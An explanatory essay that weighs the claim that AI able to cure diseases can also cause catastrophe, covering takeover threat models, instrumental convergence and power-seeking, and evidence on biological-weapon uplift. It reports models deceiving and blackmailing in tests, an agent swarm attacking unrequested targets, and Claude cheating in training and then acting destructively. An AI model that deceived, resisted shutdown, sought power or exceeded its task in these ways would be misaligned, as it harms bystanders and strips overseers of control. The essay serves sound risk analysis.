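# The argument that AI's beneficial and catastrophic capabilities are inseparable

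## What is being claimed, and who claims it?

The inseparability claim is that any AI able to deliver transformative benefits is also able to cause, or help cause, a catastrophe. A transformative benefit is a gain on the scale of curing major diseases or compressing decades of science into years. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or a lasting loss of human control over society. People who run the leading AI companies make some version of this claim, as do some of the writers who most want those companies to stop.

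### Systems, abilities and routes to disaster

Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "an AI". A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task. For example, the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can each debug a program, explain a blood test and draft a contract. A narrow system does well in only one domain. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. An agent is an AI that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or buying supplies. A general-purpose model is not necessarily an agent, since it may only answer questions, and an agent can be narrow, like a program that only trades shares.

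Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A surgeon is capable of killing a patient but has almost no propensity to do so. The inseparability claim concerns capability, so a person can accept it and still expect AI to turn out well.

Semafor condensed a long essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, into three ways a catastrophe could happen: individuals create biological weapons, autocratic states use AI for repression, or the AI itself seizes power. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with an AI that does what they ask. A government or company that uses AI to seize power is also misusing it, on a larger scale, and leaves everyone else under rulers they can no longer remove. The third, loss of control, is different because the AI pursues goals its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it. An AI that reliably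 obeyed its operators would prevent loss of control but not misuse.

### One definition for the benefits and the risks

Amodei (2026) states the claim plainly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He then came to believe that AI, because it captures "the incredible power of cognition", could do both great good and great harm, "much like the human mind itself".

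Two earlier essays supply the detail. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), described what AI could do for health, poverty and government if everything went right, and remarked that most people underestimate the upside and the risks alike. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned to what could go wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered that second essay on 26 January 2026 and called it a sequel to the first. For the sequel Amodei copied out the definition of "powerful AI" that he had written for the essay on benefits. It has six properties:

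- The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics.
- It has every interface available to a person who works remotely, from text and video to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it on its own, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
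- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one.

His own summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In the essay on benefits, this entity cures the diseases. Amodei describes it as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or by instructing people, and invents new methods of measurement. He admires AlphaFold, but insists that he is not talking about a tool for analysing data. Much of the progress in biology comes from a handful of discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and he thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

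In the essay on risks the same entity is a security problem. Amodei asks his readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and that a national security adviser has to report on them. The adviser would want to know whether the newcomers were hostile, whether terrorists could hire them, and whether some dictator or company already owned them. (Amodei's list also includes mass unemployment and the shocks of very rapid technical change, even if the newcomers were peaceful.)

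This country's ability to take over the world follows from its definition, but whether it would try is an open empirical question. He writes that if for some reason it chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", and he calls the "if it chose to" part the key question. He does not accept that training inevitably produces an AI that seeks power. He also does not accept that an AI trained to follow instructions cannot go wrong, since developers have already seen models deceive and blackmail in tests.

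For misuse, the link with the benefits is more direct. Amodei argues that the people who could release a plague today are mostly highly educated, with promising careers and a lot to lose, and seldom want to. Giving everyone access to a genius-level AI would extend that ability to people who have the motive but lack the training. This could happen even if the AI had no bad tendencies of its own, as long as it helped a murderer as readily as it helped a medical student.

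### What other heads of laboratories have said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also paired benefit with danger several times, though the link between them varies. On 10 June 2025 he wrote on his blog, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, that "a small new capability can create a hugely positive impact" when hundreds of millions of people rely on a system, and that a small misalignment (a mismatch between what the AI pursues and what people want) can do a great deal of harm for the same reason. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compared AI with the electrification of rural America in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that transformative technologies "can concentrate power, or they can broaden it", and that automating everything entirely "would be dangerous". On another occasion, covered in TechRadar's *'AI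 will also present new threats to society'*, Altman predicted both faster cures for diseases and new threats to society, and he thought the threats were too large for any one company to handle.

Sam Altman came closest to the inseparability claim before the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, when he linked both AI's benefits and its risks to its rising capability. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that AI could be like "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery" or like an industrial revolution of "upheaval and disarray". According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech, he also said that the rapid growth of AI's abilities is making both the benefits and the risks more immediate. He said that as systems become more capable and autonomous, they become more likely to outpace institutions,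 concentrate power, or make decisions that people can neither understand nor control.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow the work down, as did Altman and Elon Musk of xAI. His support suggests that Hassabis takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't show where he thinks the risk comes from.

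### The writers who would not build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They grant that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at thinking, could help medicine find cures for cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing far sooner. Delay would therefore lead to more deaths, they write, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people".

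Their reason is that alignment does not happen by default. An AI that powerful would have to care about people in just the right way, and they think a developer in a hurry will almost certainly fail to bring this about. They and Amodei largely agree on what such a system could do but disagree on what it would do. Amodei treats its behavior as uncertain and open to influence, while they regard it as close to settled if the work is rushed.

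Yudkowsky and Soares also want more work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, the preservation of dying people's brains until medicine can revive them, and narrowly focused AI to speed up the research. They concede that this route is slower than a friendly superintelligence would be. Since they recommend narrow AI for medicine, they do not hold the strongest version of the inseparability claim, on which no AI could deliver such benefits without also having the power to cause a catastrophe.

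### Four versions of the claim

People use much the same words for at least four different claims, and someone can consistently accept one and reject another:

- The same system can do both.
- Learning one ability teaches the other.
- The knowledge produced serves both ends.
- Anything powerful enough to remake the world can ruin it.

"The same system can do both" is a claim about a particular AI once it exists. Amodei's shared definition of powerful AI commits him to this claim, since a "country of geniuses" that can run a thousand cancer projects can also run harmful ones. The claim leaves open whether someone could build a different system with only the beneficial abilities.

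The claim that "learning one ability teaches the other" is about training. On this view, a developer who trains a model to be superb at designing vaccines also gets a capable designer of pathogens, even if unwanted, because both tasks draw on the same understanding. Amodei's remarks on scaling lean toward this view. Amodei writes that as developers add computing power and training tasks, models get better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports gains in biology and physics similar to those in programming. But abilities could also improve together because the developer trained for all of them, without one teaching another.

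"The knowledge produced serves both ends" is a claim about the AI's results, and would hold even if someone switched the AI off afterwards. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. Amodei gives the example of mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and medicines made from molecules of the opposite handedness might last longer in the body. But existing enzymes might be unable to break down a complete mirror organism that could reproduce, so it could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on earth. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei fears that an AI far more capable than today's could work out how to make them much sooner and help someone do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research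 organisation Forethought, argues more broadly that AI that can substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, along with a wide range of "grand challenges".

The claim that "anything powerful enough to remake the world can ruin it" is about how much power something has, and does not depend on biology or on how training works. Anyone or anything that could end most disease and transform the economy within a few years would have enough leverage over the world to wreck it. The country of geniuses fits this description, and so does the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A program that only predicts protein structures does not obviously fit it.

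The differences matter because the versions rule out different remedies. If it is true only that the same system can do both, a developer can build another system with only the beneficial capabilities. If learning one ability teaches the other, that plan fails during training, and the developer has to restrain the finished model instead. Restraining the model does little if the knowledge it produces serves both ends, because the knowledge spreads even when the model is contained. And if anything powerful enough to remake the world can ruin it, the only decisions left are how much power to build and whom to trust with it.

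### Opposite policies from a shared premise

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", arguing that other companies or authoritarian states would carry on. He allowed for a slight moderation of the pace, with export controls on chips to buy time. By September, however, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought a swarm with the same misalignment but greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage.

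Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November Amodei added an outline for legislation, with audits and with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He objects to picturing AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds. He thinks that whether a model helps to build a weapon depends on its safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train and inspect it. The plan fits the view that beneficial and dangerous capabilities will arrive together, and it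 tries to manage what models tend to do and who can use them.

Altman's policy is close to this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'* reports that at the Security Council he warned the industry against accepting too much risk "just because the benefits are too great". Altman and Pachocki had already called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed.

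Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to do it properly. They consider "now or never" a false choice. They would avoid anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer and put the effort into the slower medical routes.

Others would build only tools. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft favours superintelligence confined to particular domains such as medicine, while Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favour systems that lack the full autonomy of an agent. They can agree with Amodei that a country of geniuses would be dangerous, but they disagree with him about whether curing diseases requires one.

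## Is the argument valid, and what must it assume?

People who hold the inseparability claim rarely write it out as a proof, but the reasoning fits in three lines:

1. To deliver a transformative benefit, an AI needs certain abilities: scientific reasoning, long-range planning and action in the world.
2. Those abilities are enough for a catastrophe, if the AI or its users direct them at one.
3. So any AI that can deliver a transformative benefit can also cause a catastrophe.

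The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. But many bad arguments are valid too. For example, someone could argue that every surgeon can pick a lock, because surgeons need steady hands and steady hands are enough to pick a lock. The claim that steady hands are enough is false, because picking a lock also takes knowledge that most surgeons lack.

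### What each premise has to mean

Premise 1 has to hold for every route to the benefit, because the conclusion covers *any* AI. Amodei's two essays do not establish this. His country of geniuses could cure diseases and could also take over the world, so one route to the cures is dangerous. But another route might be safer, such as a dozen limited tools with human scientists doing the planning. To rule that out, a defender of the claim has to show that something like the geniuses is necessary for the cures, not just sufficient.

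For the argument to be valid, premise 2 must refer to the same abilities as premise 1, at the same level. "Long-range planning" might mean scheduling three months of laboratory work or evading every intelligence service for three years. If cures require the first kind of planning and a catastrophe requires the second, each premise sounds true on its own, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

Premise 2 also depends on circumstances. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) deny that a more capable AI is necessarily more dangerous. For an AI acting on its own, they also consider its autonomy, its access to outside systems, its persistence and the weakness of the safeguards around it, and they don't treat even that combination as sufficient for catastrophe. They add that people can do severe harm with an AI that has little autonomy. This makes premise 2 easier to satisfy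 for misuse than for loss of control, since a malicious user can do the planning and physical work.

A comparison of beneficial and catastrophic capabilities must also assume the same amount of human help for each. If we assume that hospitals and drug companies help the AI deliver a cure, we must also assume that a terrorist group with a laboratory helps it deliver a plague. Comparing a well-supported AI doctor with a lone AI attacker makes the capabilities look easier to separate than they are.

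### Two abilities, scored from 0 to 10

Suppose that only two abilities matter, science and autonomy. The benefit needs science 8 and autonomy 3, while a catastrophe needs science 6 and autonomy 6. (The numbers are invented.)

| System (science, autonomy) | Can deliver the benefit | Can cause the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) | yes | no |
| (8, 6) | yes | yes |
| (7, 6) | no | yes |
| (5, 9) | no | no |

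The system at (8, 3) can provide the benefit but can't cause the catastrophe, so with these numbers the inseparability claim is false. The claim holds only if the benefit needs at least as much of *every* ability as the catastrophe does. Here the benefit needs more scientific ability than the catastrophe does (8 versus 6), but less autonomy. Each further ability that a catastrophe needs, such as skill at deceiving people, adds another way the claim could fail.

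There can also be more than one route to catastrophe, which strengthens the claim. Suppose a malicious user supplies the autonomy, so that science 6 and autonomy 1 are enough for a plague. The system with science 8 and autonomy 3 is then safe from loss of control but open to misuse. A developer who wants only the benefit has to avoid every route at once.

Developers also can't choose any combination of the two abilities they like. Suppose that training always keeps autonomy one point below science. A developer who keeps training passes through (6, 5), where the system can provide neither the benefit nor the catastrophe, then (7, 6), where it can cause the catastrophe, and then (8, 7), where it can do both. The danger arrives one step before the benefit, and nobody can build the system at (8, 3), although it is logically possible. But if autonomy rises only half as fast as science, then science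 8 comes with autonomy 4, and the developer gets the benefit alone. A defender of the claim therefore needs to know how fast autonomy rises relative to science, not just that they rise together, and only measurements of real models can show this.

The claim that no such system is possible is therefore stronger than the claim that current methods can't produce one, and even Yudkowsky makes only the weaker claim. His June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with human-level ability across most fields) will kill everyone. But he writes there that he does not claim any of the difficulties is impossible to solve in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that really work, but he objects that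 nobody has one.

One item on Yudkowsky's list is close to the claim that learning one ability teaches the other. He argues that no one can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because the methods that training finds most easily for driving red cars also work for blue ones. This is a good argument when two tasks differ as superficially as the colour of a car. It is still reasonable when applied to designing vaccines and designing pathogens, but much weaker when applied to designing a drug and secretly outmanoeuvring the world's governments.

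Human beings are the usual evidence that one general ability lies behind many skills. *the basic reasons i expect agi ruin* points out that human brains can do astrophysics although evolution never selected for it. But in a comment on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online essay about whether hard tasks require goal-seeking AI, the AI researcher Richard Ngo notes that human intelligence is general and still better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI could have the opposite imbalance, excelling at science but being comparatively poor at taking over the world. He accepts that this stops helping once systems are so capable that even their weaker ability is enough for a takeover, as at (8, 6) in the table.

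If separation is impossible, research on training would not help, but if it is only beyond current methods, better ones might produce the (8, 3) system, and a conclusion based on current methods could stop being true.

### From "can" to "will"

The third line of the argument uses the word "can", so it is only about what an AI is able to do. A surgeon is able to kill a patient but almost never does. Predicting what will happen once an AI has the relevant abilities also requires knowing its propensities, who uses it, and what defences are in place.

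Amodei offers actual cases when he discusses users. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. These people had both the skill and the will to kill, but none of them used a contagious agent. Amodei thinks this is because making or obtaining one was beyond even them. If he is right, an AI that removed that barrier would change the outcome without changing anyone's motives. But his argument depends on how many such people there are, and a few cases can't show that.

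Scale is the main reason to doubt the comparison with the surgeon. For some harms, one success is enough. Suppose a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance, in a given year, of starting a pandemic with an AI's help. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. If a million doctors each had a one-in-a-million chance of curing a patient, they would cure about one patient between them. Benefits require routine success, since a treatment has to work in patient after patient and factories have to keep making it.

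The 63 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody learns from the early failures. It also depends heavily on defences. Safeguards that stop 99 in every 100 attempts would reduce it to about 1 per cent, though that risk recurs every year. A single success could still be catastrophic, but people can change how likely it is.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument about loss of control. Engineers usually learn by failing, but in *AGI Ruin* he argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", since a failure by a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody to try again. Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that there will be a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one able to kill everyone. If capability rises without a sudden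 jump, the lessons from one generation may carry over to the next. This seems right, and gradual progress would give developers more relevant practice, but it could still end in a failure that nobody survives.

Kraus also objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI steals a copy of itself and starts a plague. Kraus points out that better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would make both harder. He adds that by then there may be billions of other capable AIs, some of them on the human side. Amodei finds this less reassuring, because developers across the industry use similar training techniques, so their systems may fail in similar ways at the same time, and because some technologies favour the attacker even when the defenders outnumber them.

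### Yudkowsky's argument against "pivotal weak acts"

An obvious response to all this is to build only AI that is too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky's answer in *AGI Ruin* is that such an AI is also too weak to do anything decisive. He gets there in five steps:

- Computer chips are everywhere and AI methods keep improving, so about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
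- A developer who builds something safe and weak does nothing to stop the others. (A sponge is very safe, he remarks, and equally unhelpful.)
- Somebody therefore has to use an AI for a "pivotal act", one that prevents anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone.
- If a weak AI were enough for this, people could probably do the job already without it, and they can't.
- So the AI that performs the act must be able to kill everyone, and its builders must have designed it not to.

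His standard example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. He compares an AI this powerful to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain its design.

Given its premises, this is a serious argument, but it concerns a very unusual benefit. Stopping every other developer on earth means overcoming capable opponents, so it is not surprising if an AI that can do that could also take over. Curing Alzheimer's disease involves no such opponents, and the cure would still work even if a rival built something terrible the following year. In the two-ability example, Yudkowsky has picked a benefit whose requirements are at least as high as those of a catastrophe, so the inseparability claim is true of that benefit.

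The fourth step also needs another premise, because an AI can do things that people can't without being generally powerful. Chess programs beat grandmasters, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures. Yudkowsky must assume that whatever people lack for stopping the race is the same thing that makes an AI dangerous. That is plausible if the task is hunting down chips in the open world, but less clear if it is helping researchers work out how to align stronger systems. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover alignment techniques on its own would already be too smart and too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to be useful and still reliably refrains from murder. Neither side has shown how capable an AI can be before it becomes too dangerous to trust.

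The race might also be stopped without any AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that restraint among the powerful would only delay disaster unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. He and Soares now propose a treaty that aims at roughly that halt by monitoring most high-performance chips and banning research that could lead to superintelligence. If the treaty held, it would achieve the same thing as a pivotal act. It may be politically out of reach, but then the argument rests on a political obstacle rather than a general law about what weak AI can do.

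### Power as a means to almost any goal

A different argument tries to show directly that an AI that can cause a catastrophe will cause one. Staying in operation and having money and computing power help with almost any goal, so almost any AI, including one whose goal is to cure a disease, has a reason to want them. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence. If it is correct, giving a sufficiently capable AI a beneficial task also gives it a motive to do catastrophic harm.

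*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* applies the idea to curing cancer, in a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines ranking every possible plan by how likely it is to work. He argues that most of the plans that work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan will not respect them by accident. On this view, the danger comes from the search for a plan, so it remains even if the AI only writes plans for others to carry out.

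Ngo replied that the argument has the same structure if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster" or "take over the galaxy". It clearly fails for chess, which programs play very well without seeking power, though he is willing to grant that it works for the galaxy. Whether it works for curing cancer must therefore depend on something other than its structure. Another commenter suggested that a task is safer the easier it is and the more isolated it is from the real world. Solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, is hard but isolated, whereas founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves many people. Curing cancer seems to fall between them, because designing a molecule can be done entirely on a computer but testing it involves patients.

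Others in the discussion objected that an arbitrarily powerful AI might cheat even at chess, say by drugging its opponent. Ngo agreed, but he was asking about the *first* AI able to do each task, which needn't be arbitrarily powerful. The inseparability claim should also be judged by the first AI able to do a task. Using an overpowered system for a modest task may well be dangerous, but that doesn't show the task requires one.

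Tarsney (2025) formalises the idea mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and always picks the option with the highest expected value given its goals. To represent ignorance about those goals, he draws them at random, favouring no outcome over another. Suppose, for example, that one door leaves outcomes A, B and C open, while a second leaves only A. Whatever the agent wants, the first door is at least as good. But if one door leads to A or B and the other to C or D, someone who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict which it will choose.

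Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that it may predict little, because in many situations nobody can rank the options by power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since an option that leaves every outcome open is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent wants. So the idea is most informative about the systems people worry about most, and less informative about a medical AI with few ways to gain control of anything.

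*The Veto Variable* (2026) does not rely on random goals. If a goal requires an AI to keep running for some time, switching it off early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. This is true almost by definition, provided that the AI treats the lost success as a reason to avoid being switched off. However, other considerations can outweigh that reason, and an AI whose goal was to help until told to stop would lose nothing by stopping.

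Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: power would help with many goals, many agents will pursue power, and they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third leads to catastrophe, and the first does not imply it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

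Thorstad tests this on a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent AI is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by his own account, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. It proposed sensible strategies, and when he suggested infecting everyone, it refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as crudely as the machine in Russell's story, but much weaker evidence about how they act. A model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act badly during a long task, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

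Tarsney adds that even if AI systems do tend to seek power by default, this would be dangerous only if developers couldn't be confident they had trained the tendency out before release. He is unsure how hard that will be.

### Amodei's objection

Amodei reaches a similar conclusion from his experience of building models. In his account of the pessimists' argument, developers train an AI on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them, so the AI learns to seek power in general and later does so in the real world. He calls this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof. He says it "masks many hidden assumptions" and highlights the assumption that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal and treats everything else as a means to it.

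His company's research suggests otherwise. Models first learn from a vast amount of human writing and pick up many humanlike motives and characters, which he calls personas. He believes later training mostly selects among these personas instead of giving the model a new goal. Later training can also teach a model *how* to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

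Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it agrees with Thorstad's, and both object to the same weak step, from "power would help" to "the AI will pursue it". Their objection may weaken over time, though. Amodei himself writes that models become more coherent over long periods as they get more capable, because longer tasks require it. If developers increasingly rely on rewarding models for results, the models could come to resemble the single-minded agent of the theory. Nobody can settle this from first principles, which is what Amodei criticized the pessimists for trying to do.

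He still thinks loss of control is likely enough to take seriously, because models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of those behaviours will be persistent and some destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on, or decide that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic fixed this by telling Claude that cheating was allowed in those environments, so that cheating no longer implied anything about its character.

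This version of the worry requires far fewer assumptions than one based on a universal drive for power, but it is less definite, supporting some probability of disaster without establishing how large. Capability matters here because the same odd conviction that makes a weak model a nuisance could make a country of geniuses lethal. The argument from misuse doesn't depend on what an AI might come to want, because the user supplies the goal.

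## How much AI power do cures and catastrophes each need?

The scores in the two-ability example were invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely. But doctors know much about what slows medicine down, and researchers have begun to test whether AI helps untrained people with dangerous laboratory work. The evidence so far suggests that cures and catastrophes require different levels of AI capability, and that some kinds of catastrophe require much less than others.

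### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after it is developed. This follows if AI makes the major discoveries ten times as fast.

The factor of ten needs defending, because a science that is short of data might gain little from extra intelligence, just as an air force that is short of planes gains little from extra pilots. Amodei thinks biology would gain a lot. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made much earlier. Scientists noticed CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25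 years to realise it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could work on many at once.

He concedes several limits. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take decades. Biological data is noisy, and the body is so complex that it is hard to change one part and see what that part does. Regulation and bureaucracy add delay. Experiments also have to be repeated some minimum number of times, so he is very sceptical that even the geniuses could fit 100 years of progress into one.

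His estimate is most open to dispute on human trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge study to distinguish that from chance. The statistics support him, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work really well.

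This argument is good on the size of trials but weaker on their length. Transformer, an online publication about AI, cites Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development. She replies that improving the odds that a drug works doesn't make it faster to prove that it works, since it still takes five years to find out whether patients stay in remission for five years.

How much this matters depends on the disease. If a cancer kills most patients within a year, a cure would be obvious soon after that. A pill that prevents Alzheimer's disease in healthy 50-year-olds might take decades to prove. Doctors could shorten the wait by relying on a biomarker, such as a protein in the blood that predicts who will get ill. Both Amodei and Teslo want better biomarkers, but researchers must first show that a biomarker predicts the illness, and the data for that comes from human trials running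 at today's speed.

### What holds up a cancer drug

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026), a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues that a lack of intelligence is not the main barrier to new treatments. By some estimates, the time medical knowledge takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet the number of drugs that American regulators approve each year has stayed flat for decades. Javorsky's father died of oesophageal cancer. When he became ill in 2011, her medical textbooks put five-year survival for the disease at 20 per cent, and fourteen years later the figure was 21.9 per cent.

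In her view AI does best where it has either complete rules, as in chess, or plenty of good data, and cancer offers neither. Even AlphaFold learned from a public database of protein structures that scientists had spent decades filling. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she lists other obstacles:

- More than 90 per cent of treatments that work in mice fail in people.
- Most trials for cancer or Alzheimer's have to follow patients for five or six years, whereas COVID symptoms appeared within about ten days of exposure.
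- AI can propose far more molecules, but it can't supply more patients to test them on.
- Companies have dropped promising antibiotics because doctors use new ones sparingly, so the drugs would never earn back the cost of approval.

Javorsky is enthusiastic about today's specialised AI tools because they address particular delays. They can predict whether a compound will be toxic before anyone takes it, design new molecules, and find early breast cancers in X-rays. She also hopes AI will make CAR-T, a treatment made from a patient's own cells that costs more than $400,000, cheaper to produce. She would move money towards such tools and towards better data, like the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. The US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget was $7.2 billion, about 1.3 per cent of what she says private investors were due to spend on building superintelligence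 in 2026.

Javorsky's weakest evidence is the doubling of medical knowledge, because publishing more papers isn't the same as gaining more insight, and Amodei's argument is about a few rare discoveries by unusually able people. Her points about time, patients and money are much stronger, since these limits would slow any AI, however clever. But they would slow the specialised tools too. If progress is limited by a shortage of patients and good data, a better toxicity predictor won't end cancer in a decade either. So Javorsky gives good reasons to think that superintelligence isn't sufficient for fast cures, but she doesn't show that today's tools could produce a benefit on the scale Amodei has in mind.

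Trey Ideker, who leads a US government-funded programme in precision cancer medicine, takes a position between the two. He told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could "absolutely" make a "massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

The record so far doesn't settle the question. Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, although more than $70 billion had gone into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. That return is disappointing, and Amodei himself has said the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't delivered on their big promises. But clinical trials take so long that even a superb drug designed by AI in 2023 would probably still be in them. The absence of approved drugs is therefore weak evidence about what AI can discover, and better evidence that drugs take years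 to reach patients after they are discovered.

### Knowing how to do it, and doing it

Most of the evidence on harm concerns biological weapons. It looks alarming in studies that tested knowledge but reassuring in studies that tested laboratory work.

The Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge with 322 questions about why experiments go wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, novices using AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), novices solved eight sets of biology problems at a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone, because the novices weren't getting the best out of them.

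Laboratory work looks very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory to work without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

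AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

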